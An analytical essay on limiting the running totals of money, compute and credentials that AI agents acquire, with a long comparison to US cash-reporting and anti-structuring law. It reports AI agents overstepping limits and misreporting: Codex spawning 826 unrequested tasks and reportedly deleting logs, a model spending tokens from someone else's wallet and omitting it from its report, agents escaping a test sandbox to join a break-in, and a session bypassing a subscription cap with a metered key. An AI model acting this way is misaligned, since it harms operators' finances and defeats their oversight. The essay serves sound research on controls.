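# Cumulative limits on the resources AI agents acquire, and the law against structuring

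## How permitted acquisitions can add up to power

A cumulative limit is a rule that applies to a running total instead of to each transaction. Banking law, company law and merger control have used such limits for decades, because anyone who faces a cap on single transactions can get past it by making several smaller ones. In the United States, splitting up cash payments so that a bank will not report them is a crime called structuring. AI systems that spend money and rent computers on someone's behalf raise a similar problem, because they may have permission for each thing they acquire although nobody approved the total. In 2026, several of these systems ran up large totals.

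An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code, buying services or starting other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, define an agent as a system that works in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. A resource is anything that widens what an agent can do, including money, computing power (compute), passwords and other access credentials, data, and further running copies of the agent.

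Suppose a company lets its AI purchasing agent spend up to $500 at a time without approval, and the agent makes 40 purchases a day at that limit. It spends $20,000 a day, or $600,000 in 30 days. Because no single purchase exceeds the limit, the manager who would have to approve a $501 order may not learn of the total.

The $500 is a threshold, the amount at which a duty such as reporting, approval or stopping begins. The company compares each purchase with it separately. It could instead use aggregation, which means treating several transactions or holdings as one when comparing them with a threshold. It would then need a window, the period over which it adds up the amounts. With a threshold of $10,000 and a window of one day, the agent reaches the threshold at its twentieth purchase. If the window is one hour, an agent that spaces its purchases evenly around the clock stays far below the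 threshold, since it spends only about $830 an hour.

The $600,000 is a flow, meaning what the agent acquires during a period. A stock is what it holds at a given moment, and the two can differ widely. If the agent bought printer paper that the office used up within the week, it holds almost nothing at the end of the month, but if it bought year-long server leases, it holds 1,200 of them. An agent that collects one new password a day may also build up a large stock of access without spending anything.

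People can also make forty small purchases, but they make them slowly and tend to notice what they are doing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places forty orders because of one bad web page before anyone looks. It treats expected harm as the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and the propagation of the error. The agent's error propagates to every order the page influences until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, while a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order. A cap on single purchases limits the agent's authority but not the propagation of its errors.

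### Why resources serve almost any goal

An agent can accumulate a large total by repeating an error, but also because acquiring resources helps with its task, whatever the task is. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More compute to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors would help it win more games. It also does better to get these resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from others. Omohundro's list of ways to obtain resources runs from trade to theft and murder. Of these, trade is the one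 relevant to permitted acquisitions, because a robot that pays the asking price breaks no rule about how resources are acquired.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could go on using extra resources to check that it had made 32, provided this didn't require giving up anything that mattered to it. But Bostrom added that agents without easy ways of acquiring or using resources may often find further acquisition not worthwhile, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar strength. Most agents now working for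 businesses are in roughly that position.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite set of states, each of which carries a numerical reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*) ]

Here R(*s*) is the reward in the state itself, V\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions, or goals. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without bound. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the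 agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The theorem concerns pairs of states where the options at one include a relabelled copy of the options at the other. If you shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, the state with more options comes out ahead at least as often as it comes out behind. Under some further conditions, actions that keep options open also tend to be the best ones. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the reasoning to decision-makers that do not act optimally. But the 2019 proof is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

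### Which kinds of power the proofs cover

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much of the claim holds with fewer assumptions about goals and environments. Tarsney models the agent's choices as a decision tree. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain range of "lotteries", or probability distributions over final outcomes. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its goals are drawn in a way that favours no outcome beforehand and rules none out. Tarsney then compares four senses in which position A might give more power than position B.

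| Sense of power | A gives more power than B when | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | Chooses A more often than B, but not always |
| Interiority | A extends the range of B in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B after some outcomes swapped labels | Chooses A at least as often as B, and perhaps no more often |
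| Permuted interiority | A would extend B in every direction after such a swap | Chooses A more often than B, but not always |

Money, energy and compute belong under interiority, where the result is strongest, because they can help with whatever the agent is trying to do. Tarsney calls this link somewhat tenuous, since few resources help with every end. Acquisitions also have a price. An agent that buys compute has less cash for other things, so its new position no longer contains everything the old one did. Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely, if ever, line up as neatly as inclusion and interiority require.

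The results also leave many pairs of positions unranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, with the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that likes nine outcomes and dreads the tenth does better in the first position, because it can rule out the tenth, which would still have a 1 in 12 chance in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Which position holds more power depends on the agent's goal, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can avoid this. The theory predicts most for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It may predict rather little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky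 and closes off other good options.

An agent also may not do everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Wanting a monthly salary, robbing a bank and seeking control over humanity differ enormously in degree, and an argument that an agent will do the first does not show that it will do the last. Thorstad also objects to the theorem of Turner and colleagues on the related ground that training does not assign values by shuffling them, so a count of shuffles is weak evidence of how a trained agent will behave.

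I think this objection succeeds against the claim that agents will seek catastrophic power by default, at least as that claim now stands, but it does much less to weaken the case for watching totals. The purchasing agent can reach $600,000 without any drive towards power if its task calls for purchases and it has permission to make them. Simulations also suggest that agents can acquire resources without such a drive. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents acquired and exchanged resources without any explicit economic instructions. But they needed energy to keep operating, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents respond to scarcity than of any built-in tendency to acquire resources.

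### The loop between wealth and capability

Resources can also bring in more resources. Money buys compute, compute improves performance, and better performance earns more money. Reid and colleagues call this the capability-wealth feedback loop and treat it as the standard example of how a few agents could gain lasting influence over the environment they share with others.

The evidence for the separate links in this loop is uneven. Money plainly buys compute, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that an agent with more compute can run larger swarms, with more reasoning steps and more memory. The link from performance to money has some experimental support. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain for consumers and merchants, and found that some agents got their users much better deals than others. In Project Deal, employees of the AI company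 Anthropic let agents trade their real belongings, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, add that agents may negotiate far more often than people can, so small advantages have many more chances to accumulate. The closed loop, in which the winnings buy the next improvement, is still an extrapolation from this evidence.

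Whether such a loop keeps growing depends on the return. Suppose an agent spends $500 on compute on its first day, each dollar of compute brings in $1.10 by the next day, and the agent spends it all on more compute. Thirty days later it is spending about $8,700 a day, which it can do in 18 purchases of less than $500 each. If each dollar brings in only 90 cents, its daily spending falls to about $21 over the same period. In practice the return would probably fall as the agent used up its best opportunities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop both for a whole economy and for a single AI firm whose revenue pays for chips and data, and finds that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is complicated, because several feedback loops act at once. The single-firm case matters for limits on individual operators, because one firm can buy more chips without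 much effect on their price and so avoids most of the slowdown that rising prices would cause in a whole economy.

### Ordinary business, and totals that mislead

Most accumulation is harmless. A wholesaler's agent that buys goods for $600,000 and sells them for $630,000 has handled large sums, but its operator is $30,000 better off, which is ordinary business. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that agents could amplify the advantages of well-resourced actors, but that widely accessible agents could also reduce existing disadvantages by doing work that used to require costly expertise. A tight limit on totals would therefore restrict small firms that are catching up as well as large ones that are pulling ahead.

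More resources do not always mean more power. A thousand idle servers add little to an agent that has no work for them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether extra resources have instrumental value depends on the system and its constraints. A dollar total can also miss what matters most, since one administrator's password may add more to what an agent can do than $600,000 worth of paper would.

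Adding up all of an agent's acquisitions will mostly catch commerce, but adding up none will miss the 1,200 server leases, so a rule has to specify when separate acquisitions count as one. Forty orders for forty unrelated customers may have little in common except the agent that placed them, while forty leases for one computing cluster look like a single acquisition split into parts. The rule also has to specify whose acquisitions to add up. If the company runs five copies of its agent and each makes eight of the day's purchases, each copy spends $4,000, and a daily threshold of $10,000 per agent catches none of them. Counting by operator would solve that, provided someone can identify the operator. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues.

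## AI agents that ran up large totals in 2026

In May 2026, an AI agent tried to index DN42, a hobby network whose members practise with the technology behind the internet's backbone. About a day later, the agent's operator had a bill of $6,531.30 from Amazon. Lan Tian (2026) described the incident from the perspective of the network's members in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, with extracts from their chats.

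The operator had asked the agent to register with DN42, connect to it and index it. On May 9 the agent asked the administrators to do the registration for it, because its instructions did not let it write code in shared repositories. It said it had until the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computer rental business, would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

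Most of what the agent did next was allowed. The key gave it full access to AWS, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The index required a port scan, in which one computer probes others to find out which services they run. Lan Tian's post describes such scans as fairly common on DN42. Members usually announce a scan, let others opt out and keep the rate of requests reasonable.

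The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second. It rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, and load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Members of the network thought a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The agent then ran its set-up template repeatedly, and each run created another copy of the whole system. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the bill to these repeats.

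If the charges had built up evenly over 24 hours, they would have grown by $272 an hour and passed $500 in less than two hours. The operator found out only when Amazon charged the card. AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ, and Amazon's budget alerts use the same data. Amazon's activity log records each newly rented server within minutes, so the operator could have caught the agent early by counting servers rather than waiting for billing data. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

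The figure of $6,531.30 is fairly firm. Lan Tian published it on May 13, four days after the agent first appeared, and InfoQ gives the same amount. But both appear to rely on what a pseudonymous operator told the network's members. One member thought from the start that the talk of deadlines sounded like a scam, and Cross reports a public request for donations, which would be a motive to exaggerate. Lan Tian also has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which Amazon charges for, so the members may have added to the bill.

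### 826 tasks from one prompt

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports a much larger sum, spent by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Cross, a user asked Codex on July 10 to check the user interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 child tasks and switched to a more capable model. The work spread from the interface to back-end infrastructure, login systems, audits and release preparation. The user had not asked for most of this, and Cross calls the tasks unauthorised. But the software did not require the user to confirm the new tasks or the change of model, so it did not stop any single step.

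Cross puts the cost at an estimated $78,000. That averages about $94 a task, well below the $500 at which the imaginary purchasing agent needed its manager's approval, so a check on the cost of each task might have passed nearly all of them. The user had set no spending cap or alert. OpenAI's servers handled the requests, so the company had the data for a running total, but Cross reports no warning from OpenAI. Cross also doesn't say what ended the run.

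This estimate is much weaker than the DN42 figure. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Cross reports that counters on the user's computer showed about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks, but such counters can be misleading. In *GPT-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a Codex user first took 9.31 billion tokens for billed usage, then found that 97.9% of them were cached replay, meaning the software had sent the same stored text repeatedly.

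Another Codex user, dev112 (2026), in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, cites a billing export in which 62.2 million tokens cost about $453, or $7.28 per million. At that price, 147.9 billion tokens would cost more than a million dollars. If 97.9% of them were cached and cost nothing, the bill would be about $22,600. These are rough bounds because models and discounts differ. The $78,000 figure falls between them, so it is possible, but Cross does not explain how it was calculated or say whether OpenAI charged it.

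There are other reasons for caution. In the DN42 article, Cross mistakes Lan Tian, who only wrote about the agent, for its operator. In the Codex case, the agent reportedly deleted most of its own logs. About 2,550 older threads survived, with metadata but no record of the agent's steps, so it may never be possible to check the story.

Codex had gone wrong in a similar way shortly before. In late June, users found their Codex allowances draining while they did nothing. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced this to several faults, including one that created extra subtasks when Codex divided up tasks. OpenAI announced its findings and a fix on June 30, ten days before the alleged 826 tasks. A leftover or related fault would explain those tasks without any intention on the agent's part.

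### Fast loops, helper agents and deliberate spending

An agent can also run up a large total before a daily count would show it. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent, which corrected anomalies in its accounts, came across a corrupted entry. The tool it used to format the entry failed, and the agent kept trying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, costing about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 a call. No attacker was involved. Churchill took the story from a news site's account of the report, so the figures are third-hand. If they are right, even an hourly count would have come too late to prevent the bill.

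Helper agents make an agent's total use harder to count. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by rulestack, describes a prompt in November 2026 that kept Anthropic's coding agent busy for 23 hours. Its 22 helper agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, so a count of the main agent alone would have included at most about a third of the total. The run was about 45 times as large as the same agent's median run, which used 79.8 million tokens by rulestack's earlier count. Most of the tokens may again have been cached, as 97% were in the median run.

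Some people run up such totals on purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, used $1.3 million worth of OpenAI tokens in one month. He treats the project as a test of what software development looks like without a budget, and he estimated that the month would have cost about $300,000 without the faster, more expensive mode he chose. The $1.3 million was more than sixteen times the estimate for the 826 tasks. An alarm on totals would have flagged him first, although he was the only person in these cases who wanted the result.

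### Acts that nobody had permitted

In other 2026 incidents, the total hardly matters because a single step was already not allowed. On June 26, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to run its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there costs test tokens, which have little real-world value. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the prompt gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens.

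The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers and failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which work like passwords, and found one with enough tokens to pay the fees. Its logs show that it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. The model finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on September 25, during an audit of earlier runs.

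A limit on money spent would have missed this, since the fees were worth almost nothing. A limit on the number of accounts an agent tries to open might have caught it before the 362nd. Neither limit is necessary, though, because the model was using someone else's account, and a rule against that applies from the first token. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, which Grigera Naón quotes, the main risk was in the model's reasoning, because it decided for itself that the spending would do little harm and went ahead without the owner's consent.

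The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, involved far more agents. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI agents got around a cybersecurity test's internet restrictions and used exposed login credentials, among other means, to reach private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents could therefore use a credential that one of them had found.

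Pooling of this kind makes counting agent by agent even less useful. If ten agents find one password each and share them, each agent can use all ten but is counted as having found only one. At Hugging Face, however, the agents had broken a rule as soon as they left the test environment.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR also keeps the most systematic list of agents overstepping their bounds. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (METR, 2026), it had collected 44 cases by June 2026 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. They come from four kinds of source:

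| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of AI models' capabilities | 18 |
| System cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR grades each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. This ranges from keeping the agent within the bounds of its task to actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier by how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing, or how hard the deception would have been to discover.

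Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs. If Codex deliberately deleted most of its logs in July, it did something METR had not seen in any of these cases, which is another reason to want better evidence for the story or to suspect that the deletion was routine clean-up.

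The numbers are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Nearly half of the entries come from Anthropic's documents, which may have more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

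For cumulative limits, the larger gap is in the catalogue's definition, which covers agents that clearly acted against their user's intention. The DN42 agent was trying to do what its operator had asked, with a key its operator had given it, and the accounting agent was trying to correct the accounts. A list of clear violations will tend to miss totals that build up through permitted steps, however large. Grigera Naón mentions a public tracker at OpenAI, with 19 incidents, that has a similar bias because it records behaviour that goes against instructions or safety rules.

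### A session that carried on past its limit

The spending that dev112 described was neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. In mid-July, dev112 divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. The sessions ran on a subscription with a fixed allowance. When one session used up its allowance, scripts it had written sent the work to OpenAI's metered service, which charges for each use. The key for that service was in a settings file in the working folder. On July 19 alone, the scripts made 1,917 requests for about $453, or 24 cents a request.

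dev112 had told the sessions not to use the ChatGPT website but had never thought to forbid paid calls. As another forum member put it, the agent had in effect treated access to a billable credential as authority to spend. The organisation did have a limit on its total, $600 a month, with alerts at 80% and 100%. July still closed at $812.47. Without the charges of July 19 it would have closed at about $359.

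Codex's log showed none of these requests because they came from separate programs that Codex had started. dev112 found them on the billing dashboard. The programs could also use Google's Gemini, and Google billed for some of the work. Neither OpenAI nor Google could see the session's total spending. Only dev112's organisation could add the two bills together, and even it could not tell how much of the Gemini bill came from the agent, because its app used the same Gemini key for ordinary business.

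### What a rule on totals would have caught

| Case | Rule on the total | Rule on the single act |
|---|---|---|
| DN42 servers | Catches it early if it counts servers, a day late if it counts billed dollars | A ban on large servers blocks the first rental, but not many small ones |
| 826 Codex tasks | Catches it by counting tasks or tokens per prompt | Works only if each new task or change of model needs approval |
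| Accounting agent | Catches it if the window is a matter of minutes | Unlikely to help, since each call was part of the job |
| dev112's Codex session | Catches it if the limit stops spending and covers both companies | A ban on paid calls is enough |
| OpenClaw's creator | Flags spending that its owner intended | Nothing to forbid |
| Test wallet | Misses it if it counts money | Enough |
| Hugging Face | Might catch it by counting credentials across agents | Enough |

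The right-hand column makes rules on single acts look more effective than they are, because it is easy to write the right prohibition afterwards. dev112 wrote a list of prohibitions beforehand and left out the one that mattered. A limit on the total would not have required anyone to guess how the agent would spend the money, but it would have had to stop the spending, and dev112's $600 limit seems to have worked only as a notification. Hard caps might have stopped several of these runs, but they would have needed up-to-date spending figures.

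### Whether agents have split acquisitions on purpose

None of these cases shows an agent dividing a purchase to stay under a limit. Structuring requires a threshold and the purpose of avoiding it, so the cases with no known limit, which are most of them, are weak evidence of what agents would do if there were one. The DN42 agent had neither a budget nor an approval threshold, and the user whose prompt led to 826 tasks had set no cap. Agents commonly divide their work so that several parts can run at once, which may be why the 826 tasks resemble a split payment.

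Splitting work into small operations can defeat a limit even when no one intends it to. Cross cites a warning from the security company Forcepoint about requests that set off hundreds of further operations, each too small to trigger a rate limit. The operator's bill is the same whether or not the agent meant to avoid the limit. A rule that adds up the operations would catch both cases, while a ban on structuring would apply only if the agent or the operator split them on purpose.

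The session that dev112 described comes closest to deliberate evasion. According to dev112, the agent hit its subscription limit and then built a way around it. But by the line numbers in the post, the scripts and the check that the paid service was reachable appear in roughly the first quarter of the 4,439-line transcript, and the limit notice appears at the very end. The agent may therefore have set up the paid route before it reached any limit, simply because the key was available. Even if dev112 is right about the motive, the agent switched to another source and did not split anything.

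AI agents have shown the parts of structuring separately. The model that used the test wallet considered whether it had permission, went ahead and did not report the spending. More than half of the incidents in METR's catalogue combine overreach with some deception. An agent that can do these things could presumably also learn that orders above $500 go to a manager and place two $300 orders instead, but this is an inference from related cases.

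To prove structuring, an investigator would need a record in which the agent refers to the threshold and chooses its amounts accordingly. Agents often leave such records because many write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI had one for the test wallet, including the model's doubts about whether it had permission, but took three months to find it.

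## The US cash report and the crime of structuring

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. To stop customers from avoiding the report by bringing in smaller sums, the law requires banks to add up each customer's cash over the day, and it makes splitting up cash to avoid the report a crime. An AI agent that placed two $300 orders to stay under its manager's $500 limit would be splitting its purchases in the same way.

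The cash report goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed because criminals were making more use of banks. The Act let the Treasury set the reporting threshold, and in 1972 it chose $10,000. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Treasury had never adjusted the threshold for inflation. FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, now writes the detailed rules. A bank must report any deposit, withdrawal or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash. Before completing the transaction, it must check the identity of the person at the counter and record whom that person is acting for. Casinos and money services businesses, such as firms that wire money abroad, also file cash reports.

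A cash report records names, addresses and account numbers that investigators can search later. It does not accuse the customer, who may have sold a car or run a busy restaurant. Banks may exempt some customers, including other banks, government agencies and companies listed on the major stock exchanges. The Treasury had the power to make customers report too, but it placed the duty only on financial institutions. That later made it hard to say what a customer who split up cash had done wrong.

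### What the bank has to add up

The aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, dates from 1987. The version in force in August 2026 appears under the title *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All its branches in the country count as one bank, so $6,000 at one branch and $6,000 at another make $12,000. Cash in and cash out are totaled separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has not exceeded $10,000 in either total. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

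This total is a flow measured over one business day. It resets to zero the next business day, and the rule never requires the bank to total the cash a customer brings in over a month or a year.

The duty also depends on what the bank knows. In *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, FinCEN considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money transmitter on one day, to wire to the same person. Neither agent knew of the other payment, but the transmitter knew of both. FinCEN started from what the institution knew, so the agents' ignorance of each other's transactions did not settle whether the duty applied.

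It is harder to tell whether cash from businesses with a common owner counts as one person's, and the answer depends on all the facts. Another FinCEN ruling, also called *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, dealt with a Mr. Smith who owned most of three companies and paid the staff of all three from one account. Common ownership is not enough by itself, but FinCEN's later guidance, *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*, draws attention to Mr. Smith's habit of paying one company's expenses with another's money. An operator that runs five copies of an AI agent from a single budget is in much the same position as Mr. Smith with his payroll account.

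Banks disagree about how much they have to find out about people who bring in cash. A teller who accepts $4,000 from a courier cannot tell whether the courier will return that afternoon with $7,000. Of the banks GAO interviewed, some recorded the details of everyone who brought in cash, one large bank started at $500, and three other large banks recorded no details below $10,000. If a bank has identified none of the people involved, it can in some cases tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" and omit their details. A bank that asks fewer questions can therefore link fewer transactions, which is a weakness of any rule that depends on what the regulated party knows.

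Combining more transactions does not always make a report more useful, either. One bank told GAO of cash reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that large reports could combine unrelated transactions and obscure the money trail. Investigators opened 52.4% of the reports with more than 50 parties in fiscal year 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports, but this may be only because a report with more names matches more searches. GAO recommended simpler and clearer aggregation rules, and FinCEN agreed.

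### What the customer must not do

The structuring ban is section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It applies to everyone and covers three kinds of conduct: causing a bank not to file a report, causing it to file one with a material omission or false statement, and structuring a transaction. It also covers attempts and helping someone else to structure. In every case, the person must have acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement.

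The Treasury's regulations define structuring, although the statute does not. Under *31 CFR § 1010.100(xx)*, which the QuickCEN database reproduces, structuring can involve cash transactions of any amount, at any number of institutions and on any number of days. A person can structure alone, with others or on someone else's behalf. The standard example is breaking up a sum of more than $10,000, but it can be structuring even if no single bank receives more than $10,000 on any day.

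So the ban has no time window, but it applies only to people who aim to evade a report. A Senate committee gave examples in 1986 that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, is liable only if the aim is to prevent a report. Someone who splits $2,000 into four payments of $500 is not liable, because the bank would not have had to report $2,000. The words "any amount" therefore refer to the size of the pieces, and there must still be a report to evade.

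### Three deposits of $9,000

Suppose a customer deposits $27,000 in cash as three sums of $9,000. If she makes all three deposits at one bank on one day, the second brings the total to $18,000 and the bank has to file a report, whatever her reasons for dividing the money. The bank needs to know only that the deposits are for the same person, which the account number will usually show. If she divided the money to avoid a report, she has also committed a crime, even though the attempt failed.

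Now suppose she goes to three banks on three successive days and deposits $9,000 at each. Each deposit is below the threshold, and no bank has reason to know about the others. Even a bank that did know would have nothing to report, because the aggregation rule covers one institution's transactions on one business day. Only the structuring ban applies, and it requires evidence of what she knew and intended. A prosecutor would want to show that the $27,000 began as a single sum, for example from a sale the day before, and that she knew about the $10,000 threshold. It would help if she had asked a teller about the limit or cancelled a deposit when the teller mentioned a report. The amounts alone are weaker evidence, because a shop that takes in $9,000 a day would make the same deposits.

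| How the $27,000 arrives | What the bank must do | When the customer commits a crime |
|---|---|---|
| One day, one bank | File a cash report, if it knows the deposits are for one person | If she split the money to avoid the report, even though the bank filed it |
| Three days, one bank | File no cash report, but send a suspicious activity report if it suspects evasion | If she split the money to avoid the report |
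| Three days, three banks | File no cash report; each bank sees only $9,000 | If she split the money to avoid the report, which investigators must usually prove by combining several banks' records |

The suspicious activity report in the middle row is a separate filing, which Congress authorised in 1992. Banks use it for transactions that may involve a crime, including those that seem designed to avoid a cash report. According to GAO, financial institutions used it to report more than 900,000 structuring activities each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. These reports partly make up for the cash report's one-day window, because a bank can notice a pattern over weeks even though it doesn't have to add up transactions over that period.

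If the customer spreads $27,000 over three banks and nobody can prove she did it to avoid a cash report, no bank files one and no court can convict her of structuring. Some European and international rules narrow this gap by linking transactions without requiring proof of purpose.

### How splitting cash became a crime

US law did not ban structuring for the first sixteen years of the cash report, so prosecutors relied on two general criminal laws. One punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from a federal agency by a trick or scheme, and the other punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Neither fitted well, because the duty to report belonged to the bank, and a bank that saw only small transactions had not broken it.

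In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), the defendant had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's checks, averaging about $8,800 each, under various names, some of them false. He argued that he could not have concealed anything because he had no duty to report his transactions. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument and held that he acted wilfully if he knew about the reporting requirement and deliberately kept the banks from filing.

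Other courts disagreed. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit refused to treat structuring as a crime under the general laws. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in 1986, and so did the Eleventh Circuit itself in a later case. Some of these courts reasoned that the law imposed no duty to avoid structuring, others that it punished only limited forms of structuring. The Second Circuit sided with *Tobon-Builes*, also in 1986, so splitting up cash could be a crime in New York but not in Boston.

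Congress settled the matter in October 1986 with the Money Laundering Control Act, which created section 5324. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the section would codify *Tobon-Builes* and negate *Anzalone* and similar decisions. It would apply whether or not any single transaction was large enough to report. The Treasury introduced the aggregation rule the following year, also in response to structuring.

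### Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

It was unclear how much a customer had to know about the law to be guilty of the new offence. On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He had a week to pay, and returned on the last day with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks.

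The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He bought checks for $9,500 each, all from different banks, and used them to pay off $76,000 of his debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two checks, one each, but cancelled when the bank said it would have to file a report. Aggregation worked as the Treasury intended in those cases, since the two checks would have totaled $19,000, but the couple got around it by driving to another bank. A few weeks later Ratzlaf gave three other people cash to buy more checks for him.

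The government never claimed that Ratzlaf had obtained the cash illegally. The judge told the jury that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, and the jury convicted him of structuring. But the penalty clause in force at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. Ratzlaf argued that the government therefore also had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal.

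In January 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant something more. Courts had also read "willfully", when applied to neighbouring provisions, as requiring a purpose to disobey the law.

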